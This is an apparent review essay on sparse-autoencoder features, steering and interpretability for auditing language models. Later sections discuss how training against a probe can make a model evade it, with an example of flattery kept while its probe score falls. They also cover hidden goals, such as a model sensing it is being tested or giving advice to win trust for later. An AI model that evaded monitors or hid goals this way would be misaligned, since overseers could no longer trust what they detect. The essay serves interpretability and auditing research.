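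One of their own examples seems to have this second problem. They present a Gemma feature as hard to explain but useful for steering, with an interpretability score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32. Its description is "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". When the feature is amplified, the model continues "I heard that" with a remark about The Body Shop planning to open a new branch. Most sentences contain a word for an action, so it is hard to tell whether amplifying the feature did anything. A similar example from Qwen is more convincing. The feature's description is about numerical comparisons, and the steered text is a garbled string of measurements in feet, meters and miles.

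### The link across 90 dictionaries

Wang and colleagues trained the 90 dictionaries, each with about 16,000 features, one for every combination of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five SAE architectures and six levels of sparsity. The sparsity levels range from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

Kendall's rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This correlation is the share of dictionary pairs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable dictionary in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated.

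The correlation between interpretability and steering depends heavily on sparsity. It was 0.54 in the sparsest dictionaries, 0.35 at the next level, 0.18 at each of the next two, and −0.22 and −0.05 in the two densest groups. Each group has only 15 dictionaries, and only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. The average of the six is 0.165, with an interval that just includes zero. Part of the overall correlation may therefore come from sparsity, if sparser dictionaries tend to score better on both measures. The correlation also varied by architecture, from 0.32 to 0.42 for four of the five but −0.20 for the fifth, Gated.

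Wang and colleagues attribute the weak link between interpretability and steering to the SAE loss, which they say favours interpretable features but does nothing for steering. Their measurements support only part of this. Dictionaries that reconstructed activations better were less interpretable (a correlation of about −0.4) and slightly worse for steering (about −0.2). Denser dictionaries usually reconstruct better, which could explain both results. Whatever the cause, a developer who picks the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error probably gives up some interpretability and control.

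The three models' average steering scores are also very low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, so much of the ranking compares one poor result with another. Noise can easily hide small differences between such low scores, and it pulls correlations towards zero.

### Selecting features that steer

Since most features steer badly, Wang and colleagues looked for a quick way to find the ones that steer well. They amplified each feature tenfold while the model continued the phrase "From my experience," and measured the change in the log-probability of the most likely next token, which they call Δ Token Confidence. They kept the features that raised or lowered confidence most.

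The table gives average steering scores for this method and three alternatives: using all the features, using the 10% of features with the highest interpretability scores, and using the output score of Arad and colleagues, which measures how much a feature promotes its own associated tokens.

| Model | All features | Most interpretable tenth | Output score | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
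| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.087 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.189 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.115 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Token confidence more than doubled the steering score in every model. It beat the output score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and architecture, but did much worse for Gated dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B (0.143 against 0.389). These gains are probably somewhat too large. Wang and colleagues tried several cut-offs for each dictionary and kept the set of features with the best steering score, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

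The abstract reports that token confidence improves steering by 52.52% compared with the output score, but the gains in the table average about 30%. Gemma 2 2B improved by 41%, from 0.233 to 0.328, and the other two models improved by 37% and 13%.

The larger number comes from subtracting percentages that both use the unselected features as their baseline. On Gemma 2 2B, token confidence improved on that baseline by 146.28% and the output score by 74.87%, a difference of 71.41 percentage points. The differences for the other two models are 62.46 and 23.70 points, and the average of all three is 52.52. Both the October 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026 describe this average as a percentage improvement over the output score, but it is a gap in percentage points of the baseline score. Token confidence still outperformed the output score, by an average of 0.079 points across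 all 90 dictionaries, with an interval from 0.026 to 0.131.

### Whether the link vanishes among the best handles

Both versions also say, based on different calculations, that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after selection and can become negative.

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.069 between a dictionary's interpretability and its *percentage gain* from selection. The percentage gain is a poor measure of how well the dictionary steers afterwards. Suppose selection takes one dictionary from 0.10 to 0.30 and another from 0.25 to 0.50. The first gains 200% and the second 100%, but the second still steers better. The more interpretable dictionaries tended to start with slightly higher scores, so they had less room for large percentage gains. The correlation could therefore be near zero or negative even if they still steered better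 after selection.

The ICLR version fixes this by using the steering score after selection. The correlation then drops from 0.298 to 0.082, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.224, which is compatible with no link. This is not evidence of a negative link, because although some subgroups have negative correlations, none is clearly below zero. The only subgroup that clearly differs from zero is the TopK architecture, with a positive correlation of 0.47.

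Both versions still have a more basic problem. The interpretability score averages over a dictionary's 100 sampled features, while the steering score after selection covers only the selected ones. The correlation therefore tests whether dictionaries that are more readable on average contain features that steer better, not whether those features are themselves readable. It could be zero even if every selected feature in every dictionary had a perfect description.

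The ICLR version includes some data on individual features, which matter more to an auditor than the headline result. Wang and colleagues plotted interpretability and steering scores for every feature they tested. Highly interpretable features ranged from useless to very effective for steering, and the quarter of features that steered best spanned almost the whole range of interpretability. In Qwen, the features with the very highest steering scores also tended to be more interpretable. This is consistent with the table above, where picking the most interpretable tenth of features made steering worse in both Gemma models and slightly better in Qwen.

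So an engineer can't find features that steer well by looking for readable ones. But a feature found to steer well by other means has a fair chance of also being readable, and an engineer could use readability to choose between two features that steer equally well. These results don't suggest that doing so would mean giving up much control, although the study didn't test that directly.

### Simple baselines, and a partial reply

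Researchers also dispute whether SAEs are worth using for steering at all. Wu and colleagues compared them with prompting, finetuning and several methods that act on activations. Prompting worked best, finetuning came second, and SAEs were not competitive. If this result settled the dispute, the trade-off between readable and effective SAE features would hardly matter in practice, because engineers would control models in other ways.

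*Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, argues that the comparison was unfair to SAEs because the features had poor labels. It instead labels features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. The method records how often each feature is active in each post and finds the tag that best matches this pattern. It drops rare tags and features with very low output scores, keeps the 50 best matches and tunes the steering strength separately for each.

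On Gemma 2 9B, features chosen this way steered about as well as LoRA, which finetunes a model by training a small set of added weights. They steered less well than prompting, although the paper's title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The steered outputs expressed the concept almost as well as the prompted ones, and much of the gap was in fluency and relevance. The same method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

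Better labels explain only part of the improvement, because the selected features also steered better than random ones when both groups kept their original machine-written labels. This held even without the output-score filter, so a close match between a feature and a human tag was itself a sign that the feature would steer. This result is more encouraging for steering with interpretable features than Wang and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible. A tag such as "baseball" is a simple topic that people already use, unlike a description such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts". Features that match simple topics may be both easy to name and easy to steer with.

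However, the method keeps only the 50 features, out of thousands, that best match a tag. This shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but an engineer who needs to control one particular behaviour may not find a feature for it among them. A behaviour like sycophancy is also harder to tag than a topic like baseball.

The paper also finds that very sparse dictionaries steer no better than denser ones, and presents this as a contrast with Wang and colleagues. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because Wang and colleagues found that interpretability *predicts* steering best in sparse dictionaries. That can be true even if sparse and dense dictionaries steer equally well on average.

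Both sides rely on a judge model, and the judge makes mistakes. When a feature for "training" filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the judge gave it 0 for concept. It also gave 0 to a feature for Spain that made the model write code comments in Spanish. Errors like these lower the scores of features that have a real effect but a narrow label. In a trial, Danish students rated some responses more generously than the judge did, but the trial was too small to establish a bias towards any method.

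### Side effects and random seeds

The AxBench score penalizes a feature that ruins the response, but it can miss less obvious side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured two of them for 300 features in each of four models. One is instability, where the same feature pushes the output in different directions in different contexts. The other is collateral change, measured as the number of features that moved in a later layer relative to the size of the effect on the output.

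The stability of a feature's effect varied widely between models. Duan compared the effect in each context with the average effect, on a scale where 1 means the two always lie along the same line. The features expected to behave best averaged 0.88 in Pythia 70M and 0.61 in GPT-2 small, but only 0.22 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.17 in Gemma 2 2B. In the two larger models, even these features' effects depended mostly on context. An engineer who tests such a feature on a few prompts could easily misjudge what it does on others.

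Duan could partly predict these problems without steering, from properties such as how close a feature's direction lies to its neighbours and how strongly it directly affects the output tokens. The useful properties and the size of the benefit differed between models. In GPT-2, features predicted to be clean were more stable and less disruptive than those predicted to be messy. In Llama, they caused about a quarter less collateral change but were no more stable. Duan did not include interpretability among the predictors, so it is still unknown whether readable features have fewer side effects.

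Another complication is that SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs with identical settings can produce different dictionaries. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, measured how much this affects steering. The model estimates the brightness of galaxies from images and a map of where the survey detected an object. Shifting the map makes the estimate collapse even though the image is unchanged. Kendiukhov tried to repair the estimate by steering with features that were much more active when the map was correct.

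The 15 dictionaries in the test restored between 26% and 75% of the lost brightness. Three that differed only in their random seed restored 63%, 64% and 46%. The difference of means restored 64%, which was better than 13 of the 15 dictionaries. Judging by when they were active, the features all looked like the right ones, but this didn't guarantee much control. Reconstruction error didn't predict how well a dictionary steered either. The dictionary with the lowest error restored 54%, while the best one for steering had the highest error and used only about a tenth of its features.

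This was a single task on an astronomy model, and seeds may matter less in the study of 90 language-model dictionaries, where each score averages over 100 features. But Wang and colleagues trained only one dictionary per combination of settings, so they can't separate the effect of a setting from the effect of the seed. If seeds account for much of the variation, the true correlation between interpretability and steering could be stronger than 0.298. In that case, a developer who wants a good steering dictionary should train several and test each one, and an auditor who gets a poor dictionary might do better by training another with a new seed.

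### What the score leaves out for an auditor

All these comparisons treat the automated score as a measure of legibility, but an auditor needs to know more than the score tests. Suppose a feature is active whenever a text mentions deception, and the judge describes it as "deceptive intent". Random passages rarely mention deception, so this description would separate them from the active ones almost perfectly. But the auditor has to know whether the feature represents the model's own intention to deceive or just the topic. Telling the two apart requires passages chosen for that purpose, such as a news report about fraud. The scored passages are also only 21 tokens long, while a hidden goal may be apparent only over a whole conversation.

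The score also does little to detect features that fail to activate on some relevant text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this by giving a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asking it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They didn't give the model a written description of the feature, so a bad label couldn't cause a low result.

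In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check the quality of the new passages, people compared them with the originals. They judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it, so the failures came mostly from the features rather than from poor passages.

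About 6% of the highly rated features therefore missed at least half of the cases they seemed to cover. An auditor doesn't know which 6%, and a feature for harmful requests that fails to activate on half of them would give false reassurance. The share could well be higher among rare features, which might include one for a hidden goal. Tian and colleagues could only test features that appeared often enough in two million tokens and stayed active on shortened passages, which excluded about four-fifths of those they sampled.

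The automated score can also underrate how interpretable a feature is. Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. Most seemed readable, and they attributed the low scores to noise in the test. The same may be true of some features that steer well but that Wang and colleagues class as hard to interpret. A person could find out by reading each feature's examples directly, which is practical for a developer who relies on a few dozen features.

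Choosing a dictionary by its average interpretability may even make missed cases more common. Wang and colleagues got their highest interpretability scores from sparser dictionaries, whereas Tian and colleagues found that features in sparser dictionaries were slightly less sensitive. Dictionary size has a clearer effect on sensitivity, which averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. An auditor searching for an unknown goal has good reason to want the larger dictionary, because it has more features that might represent the goal, but its features are, on average, more likely to fail to activate when they should.

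## Dictionaries trained for effect on the output

Engineers usually train a dictionary first and then search it for features that steer the model, but they can also train the dictionary for the effect they want on the output. Where researchers have measured legibility afterwards, it has declined only slightly, which is evidence that control doesn't have to come at the expense of legibility. However, a dictionary trained this way may lack a feature for what an auditor is looking for.

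### Matching the output instead of the activations

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error in the SAE loss with a measure of how much the SAE disturbs the model's output. They swap a layer's activations for the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers and compare the new next-token probabilities, ŷ, with the original ones, y. The loss for this end-to-end SAE is

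L = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖h‖₁

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. The other term is the usual sparsity penalty. Training updates only the SAE's weights, not the model's.

One risk is that the later layers may produce the right output from the reconstruction through computations the model doesn't normally use. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a downstream version, which adds a penalty for changing the activations at later layers. They compared both versions with a standard SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using three dictionaries that worsened the model's predictions by roughly similar amounts.

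| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (standard) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both end-to-end versions needed at most about half as many active features as the standard SAE. With equal numbers of active features, they did less than half as much damage. Training them took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

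These figures describe the reconstruction as a whole. Braun and colleagues did not steer with individual features, so the results don't show that changing one feature changes behaviour predictably.

The output-only version did reproduce the model's output by unusual routes. Its reconstructions led to later-layer activations much further from the originals, and the reconstructions were only about 31% as long as the original activations at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10. Two runs with different random seeds also learned quite different features, whereas the standard and downstream versions learned similar ones each time. Output-only features may describe just one of many ways to get the same output, so an auditor should be wary of treating them as an account of how the model works.

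A later variant of this training needs much less compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes SAEs trained on ordinary reconstruction for the first 475 million tokens and on a combined loss, KL plus reconstruction error, for only the last 25 million. The experiments cover Gemma 2 2B at four sparsity levels and Pythia 160M. This schedule has a practical advantage for auditors, because the developer can save the dictionary just before the last stage and give them both versions.

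### Are end-to-end features harder to read?

Braun and colleagues scored about 200 features per dictionary with an automated test like the one Wang and colleagues used, except that the judge model predicted how active each feature was on 20 strongly activating examples.

When the downstream and standard SAEs had similar numbers of active features, their average scores differed by at most 0.03 at all three layers tested, with no statistically clear differences. When the two SAEs instead worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts, the downstream features scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. Sparsity probably explains the gain, because the downstream SAE at layer 6 had about half as many active features in that comparison. A developer can therefore use end-to-end training to get a more faithful dictionary at the same legibility,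 or a sparser and somewhat more legible one at the same faithfulness.

The paper's abstract says that end-to-end training doesn't make SAEs less interpretable, but the published comparison covers only the downstream version. The output-only version, which is the purest case of training for effect, could be less interpretable. The comparison also didn't measure sensitivity, because it used only examples that strongly activate each feature.

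Reading the features by hand shows that the standard SAE distinguishes more contexts. It had separate features for "led by", "killed by", "posted by" and many similar phrases, while each downstream feature in the same group responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. In another group, which promotes sentence openers such as "However" and "Finally", the standard SAE had 67 features and the downstream SAE had 3. The shorter list is easier to read, but an auditor would need another source of information to distinguish the contexts.

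### Information the output does not currently use

An end-to-end loss can remove information from the dictionary even though the information is still in the model. Suppose the model represents something at strength a, along a direction at right angles to everything else, and the later layers ignore it. If a standard SAE includes this at strength s, the contribution to the loss is

(a − s)² + λs

Leaving the feature out adds a² to the loss. The best strength is a − λ/2, so training favours keeping the feature whenever a is greater than λ/2. In the output-only loss, the feature adds only λs, because the output is the same with or without it, so training favours dropping it however large a is.

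The downstream version gives unused information some protection. Each layer of GPT-2 adds its result to a running total, so information from an early layer is often still present in later layers, and the extra penalty encourages the SAE to preserve it. The short fine-tuning variant also keeps reconstruction error in its loss, so the dictionary can still include unused information, though it competes with features that reduce both terms of the loss.

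Braun and colleagues found a case where the protection was not enough. At layer 10, the downstream SAE preserved the direction along which activations vary most almost perfectly at the first token of a text, but at other tokens the correlation between the original and reconstructed values was only 0.262. When they replaced the values at those tokens with values from other texts, the model's output changed little. The KL divergence was 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 main directions they tried. The standard SAE had a cluster of 593 features pointing away from this direction, compared with 2 in the downstream SAE. The weight on later-layer activations was fifty times lower at layer 10 than at layers 2 and 6, which may have contributed to the poor reconstruction.

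Braun and colleagues define a feature as functionally important if it helps explain the model's behaviour on the training distribution, but an auditor often cares about rarer situations. Suppose a model represents whether it is being tested, but this affects its behaviour only when it has a chance to break a rule. On ordinary web text, the output would hardly depend on this signal, so an output-only SAE trained on that text would be unlikely to include it. A standard SAE could also miss a weak signal, but it would not discard a strong one just because it had little effect on the output.

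Braun and colleagues consider a related objection, that a measure of explained performance may stop being a good measure once it becomes the training target. They reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the model's performance. That is a good reason to use end-to-end SAEs to explain ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't address information that the model represents and has not yet used.

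### Directions fitted to a chosen target

End-to-end SAEs still learn their features without labels. If engineers already know which concept they want to control, they can train a direction for it. Wu and colleagues introduced one such method, ReFT-r1, together with AxBench. ReFT-r1 learns a direction from examples labelled with the concept, so that adding it to the model's activations makes the desired text more likely and projecting activations onto it detects the concept. It did well at detection and steered much better than the SAEs, though less well than prompting.

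A direction like this has a name, which makes it legible in a limited sense. An auditor can learn from the name which concept the engineer intended, and from detection tests whether the direction tracks that concept on labelled examples. But neither the name nor the tests can rule out that the direction also responds to something else.

Other methods use an existing SAE to specify the desired effect. SAE-TS, from 2024, learns how changes to a model's activations affect SAE features in general, so that an engineer can pick a feature and find a vector that increases it. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) instead starts from a set of example texts and looks for a vector that makes the whole pattern of active features resemble the pattern on those texts.

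Morise first records how often each feature is active in two sets of text. If a feature is active with probability p in one and q in the other, and m is the average of p and q, the difference between the sets is

j = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is zero when p and q are equal and largest when the feature is always active in one set and never in the other. Morise adds up j over all features, then builds a steering vector by adding one feature at a time, choosing whichever is predicted to bring the total down most. A separate limit excludes features that would push the model too far from a reference set of text.

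In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote questions about given topics, and only the steering determined their kind. For four of the seven kinds, such as questions about consequences or alternatives, a judge model identified the intended kind more than 90% of the time at the best steering strength. The other three reached about 60 to 70%. Stronger steering eventually made the questions less fluent. On Gemma 2 9B, steering beat a prompt asking for the intended kind for five of the seven kinds. However, Morise reports the best result from several steering strengths and limits for each kind, which gives steering an advantage over a fixed prompt.

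The calculation predicts the effect on features by passing the planned change back through the same SAE, without running the model's later layers. It therefore did not guarantee success on actual questions, which makes that success a real test of the method. The features are chosen without regard to legibility, which Morise argues is not obviously the best route to effective steering. Each Gemma vector combined 100 features, so an auditor would get a list of 100, some of which might have useful labels. But fitting a vector leaves the underlying SAE unchanged, so the auditor can still read it.

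### A language model with named concepts built in

The most ambitious approach is to give a model named units from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs with about 33,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones. Unlike most language models, it fills in masked tokens within blocks of text. After its last layer, it rewrites each activation x as

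x = k + u + r

where k is a weighted sum of the directions for named concepts, u is the same for unnamed concepts and r is the remainder. The final step from activations to token scores is linear, so the score of each possible token splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the remainder.

The training objective has four parts:

L = L_text + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rest + λ₃L_overlap

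L_text rewards predicting the masked tokens, and L_concept rewards recognizing which named concepts appear in a passage. L_rest trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones don't capture, and L_overlap penalizes statistical dependence between the two groups. To get the concept labels, the team had a language model tag 44 million passages, then grouped the roughly 500 million tags into a fixed list.

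Madsen and colleagues report that concepts accounted for 87.6% of the contributions to token scores in the finished base model, up from 85.1% before the last stage of its training. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction an auditor could explain in words. They also had a judge model rate how well each named concept's label fits the tokens that concept promotes most. The average was 3.77 out of 5, which suggests that most labels are at least roughly right.

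Even a perfect score would cover only the final step of the computation. If a model recommends a company's products because it has a hidden goal of promoting them, the concept contributions might correctly list "consumer electronics" and "positive review" without explaining why those concepts became active. The computation that activates them happens in the ordinary layers before the concept units, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to have made the whole model understandable.

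### What named concepts cost

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't measure how much the concepts themselves lower scores. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests and five comparable models averaged about 45%. Differences in data and training could account for much of this gap.

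A better test is to train the same kind of model with and without concepts. Madsen and colleagues did this at a range of smaller sizes, for both masked and ordinary next-token models. As computing power increased, prediction loss fell at least as quickly in the models with concepts as in those without, and all four interpretability measures improved with scale. The trend probably makes the concept models look somewhat better than they are. The concept units make up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of the 8B one, which holds back the small models and makes progress look steeper, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Still, there is no sign that adding concepts harms prediction more as models grow.

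The remainder r helps preserve performance. In a smaller test model, removing it forced every prediction through the concepts and lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, from about 36% to 31%. The team kept the remainder, so a model can use information that no concept represents, although an auditor can see how much the remainder contributed to a given token.

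Named units did not automatically give control over the output either. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts in a steering test never became active, however strongly the team steered along their directions. Steering scored 1.02 out of 2 on a combination of concept and text quality, compared with 1.16 for prompting. The team then trained the model to respond to steering by rewarding it for activating the injected concept and for producing tokens that express it.

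In a controlled comparison, this extra training raised the steering score from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly by improving text quality. Benchmark results barely changed, so training for control seems to have done little harm to capability here. Its effect on legibility is harder to judge, because rewarding tokens that express a concept also directly improves results on the label test, which is based on the tokens each concept promotes.

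A label can also be accurate but incomplete, because the unit carries information the label doesn't describe. Researchers call this leakage. For example, a "sports" unit might also encode gender, perhaps by activating slightly more in texts about men. Its contribution to each token would still be numerically correct, and its top tokens would still be about sport, so the label test would not reveal the problem.

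Madsen and colleagues tried to limit leakage by often replacing the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels during training, which leaves less room for extra information. They phased this out by the end of the last stage because the correct labels aren't available when people use the model. From then on, the pressure to predict text could push extra information into the named units. None of their four interpretability measures tests for this directly. The closest one measures overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 after instruction tuning. An auditor could test for leakage by checking whether the "sports" unit's activation predicts gender in texts that are all about sport.

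### Goals that nobody named

Like a set of probes, a set of trained directions such as those from ReFT-r1 has no entry for a goal nobody named. Adding entries helps less than one might expect, because labels such as Steerling's describe passages of text. If one model gives honest advice and another gives the same advice to win the user's trust for later, the two passages are identical and get the same labels, even though the models' goals differ.

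Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their list is mostly topics from the training text, although it also has categories for tone, demographics and alignment. The unnamed concepts are more promising for discovery, because a hidden goal could correspond to one of them, and an auditor could try to interpret that concept like any other SAE feature.

A long list of named concepts can mislead an auditor if the dictionary has no unnamed concepts and no remainder. A model's activations usually have a few thousand dimensions, so 33,000 directions can span the whole space. The dictionary can then express any activation, including one that represents a hidden goal, as a combination of named concepts. The auditor would see familiar labels, with no sign that anything was missing.

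Standard SAEs also have gaps, and *Steering LLMs?* notes that their features are not guaranteed to be a complete list. Those gaps come from the data and the loss, while the gaps in a labelled dictionary depend on what its developers thought to include. A labelled dictionary is therefore most likely to miss the goals its developers didn't expect.

### Training another dictionary or reading neurons

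An auditor with access to activations can work around most of these problems. If the developer used an end-to-end SAE, the auditor can train a standard one on the same layer and compare the two. Features that appear only in the standard SAE are worth checking, since they may represent information the model holds but rarely uses. The auditor can also train an SAE on the layers of Steerling before its concept units, but the concepts have already shaped the model during training, and there is no version trained without them for comparison.

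Training another dictionary takes a lot of compute, but the auditor may not need one. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied neurons directly. Neurons are the individual numbers inside a layer's feed-forward block. Researchers have generally considered them too hard to interpret, because one neuron can respond to many unrelated things. But the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives neurons a special role that arbitrary directions in the activations don't have.

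The team tested whether a small group of neurons, called a circuit, could account for a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence beginnings such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They then kept the circuit's neurons as they were and set all the others to their average values. If m is the model's preference for the right verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

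where "with nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full preference. They also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit and checking that the preference disappeared.

About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, which made neurons about as efficient as SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the feed-forward block's output, where circuits needed about 100 times as many units. Arora and colleagues also used a better estimate of each neuron's importance, which takes a single backward pass through the model. In another task, where the model had to name the capital of the state a city is in, they found small groups of neurons for the step from city to state, and steering these groups changed the answer.

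This makes neurons a useful fallback for confirming a suspicion. The auditor can start from a worrying output, find the neurons behind it and test them, without training anything. Neurons are less helpful for discovery, because the method needs a behaviour to start from. Even a small circuit may be hard to read, since the auditor still has to work out what 200 neurons represent, and a hidden goal is likely to be harder to recognize than a plural noun.

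An outside auditor may have neither option, since both require access to the model's activations, and finding a circuit also requires backward passes. If the developer supplies only a set of handles, the auditor can steer with them and perhaps monitor the concepts they stand for, but can't look for anything else.

How much the auditor loses depends on the form of the handles. If the developer provides the directions and the exact dot product of each activation with every direction, the auditor can solve for the full activations and train any tool on them, as long as there are at least as many independent directions as dimensions. A few dozen directions are not enough, and neither is a list of active concepts like Steerling's, which uses at most 32 named concepts per token. An auditor who can't get the activations should at least ask how much of each important output came from unnamed concepts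 and the remainder.

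## Training a model through its own representations

Training another dictionary helps an auditor less when the developer has used internal representations to train the model itself, because the original activations are gone.

Most methods of this kind fit the objective from Fel and colleagues, which adds λω, a weighted penalty on an unwanted concept, to the task loss R. The penalty matters when a model can do equally well on a task in several ways. For example, a coding model can pass its tests by solving the problem or by finding the expected answers in a file, and R may be the same either way. A penalty on looking up the answers then makes training favor solving the problem.

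However, the penalty doesn't rule out looking them up. If doing so lowers R by 0.5 and raises ω by 1, it still lowers R + λω when λ is 0.3, but not when λ is 1.

### Expression and reliance

A penalty can target the expression of a concept (its presence in the model's outputs or activations) or the model's reliance on that concept to produce its answer. For example, a model that scores résumés may represent an applicant's gender, perhaps because the résumé lists a women's football team, without using it in the score. A penalty on internal expression pushes training to remove gender from the activations. A penalty on reliance lets the model represent gender as long as changing it leaves the score the same.

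An auditor would usually prefer the reliance penalty. If gender is still in the activations, the auditor can train a probe for it and check whether changing the gender coordinate changes the score. If training has removed gender from one layer, a probe there won't detect it, and the auditor has to look elsewhere for signs that the model still uses it.

Penalizing a model for representing a concept internally can also backfire. A model has to recognize that a request is harmful in order to refuse it, so it should use the concept of harm without writing harmful text.

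Any reader model can score a text for expression, but reliance is a property of the model's own computation. Someone who reads a résumé can see that it mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it. To measure this, Fel and colleagues split the model at one layer. The layers below produce the activation z, and the layers above turn it into a score s(z). The simplest measure of reliance is the slope of the score along the concept direction v:

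ν = ∇s(z) · v

The penalty ω is the average of ν² over the examples. A variant called Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by z · v, the amount of the concept in the activation. Other variants delete an applicant's gender coordinate, or swap it for another applicant's, and measure how much the score changes.

Suppose the résumé score is 2e + 0.5g, where e is experience and g is +1 or −1 depending on gender. The slope along gender is 0.5, so the simple penalty and Gradient × Input both equal 0.25. The simple penalty falls only if training lowers the 0.5 weight. Gradient × Input also falls if the layers below shrink g. If they shrink it to ±0.1, Gradient × Input drops to 0.0025 with the weight still at 0.5. So a penalty meant to stop the model from using a concept can instead stop it from representing the concept.

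Fel and colleagues saw this happen on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, when they trained the whole vision model rather than only the classifier on top. When they applied the penalty at the last layer, the simple version left land and water backgrounds easy to tell apart in the activations, while Gradient × Input made them collapse onto each other. When they applied it at a middle layer, the original background direction still distinguished the two backgrounds after training with either version.

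### Attached and detached scores

For a model that writes text, the expression penalty is an average over the texts it might write. Let π(τ) be the probability of a text τ, and let c(τ) be its cost, for example the sum of a probe's scores over its tokens. The penalty is then ω = E[c(τ)], and the product rule gives its gradient:

∇ω = E[c(τ) ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇c(τ)]

The term with ∇log π changes which texts the model writes, making those with high c less likely. The term with ∇c changes the scored activations directly, which lowers c for a text without changing its words.

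Suppose a model flatters the user in 40% of its replies, and training penalizes each reply by a probe's score, which is 5 for flattering replies and 0 for others. The average penalty is 0.4 × 5 = 2. Training can reduce it to 1 by making the model flatter half as often, or by changing the activations so that the same flattery scores 2.5. In the second case, the user gets as much flattery as before and the probe has become a worse monitor.

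With an attached score, training uses both terms, because gradients flow through the probe into the activations. With a detached score, the engineer treats the probe's output as a plain number, like any other reward, and only the ∇log π term remains. Detaching removes the direct pressure on the activations, but the probe's readings can still shift as the words change, because the same weights produce both the words and the activations. Fel and colleagues note that a model can learn to evade a probe in either setting.

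Engineers can prevent this problem by computing the score on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads whatever the trained model writes, and a given text always gets the same score. Changes in the trained model's activations then can't affect the reward, although the model can still find wordings that the copy wrongly scores as harmless. A different model can also do the scoring, as in a reward-hacking experiment by Fel and colleagues. Both options require extra computation, and neither can measure whether the trained model relies on a feature such as gender, because the scoring model may not use the same features.

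The engineer also has to decide whether to keep the concept direction fixed or recompute it during training. On Waterbirds, when the direction was fixed, the vision model began representing the background along a new direction that the penalty didn't affect. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps raised accuracy on the worst group from about 85% to 95%. How often to recompute it depends on how fast the concept moves, which depends on the learning rate and on how useful the concept is for the task. Recomputing also requires labelled examples throughout training. An auditor should ask for those examples, which are needed to train a new probe afterwards.

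### Probe scores as rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, February 2026) used probe scores to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own hallucinations, or false claims, a method it calls reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). A strong model with web search can check facts, but running one at every training step is expensive. The researchers instead used one to label a set of examples, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels.

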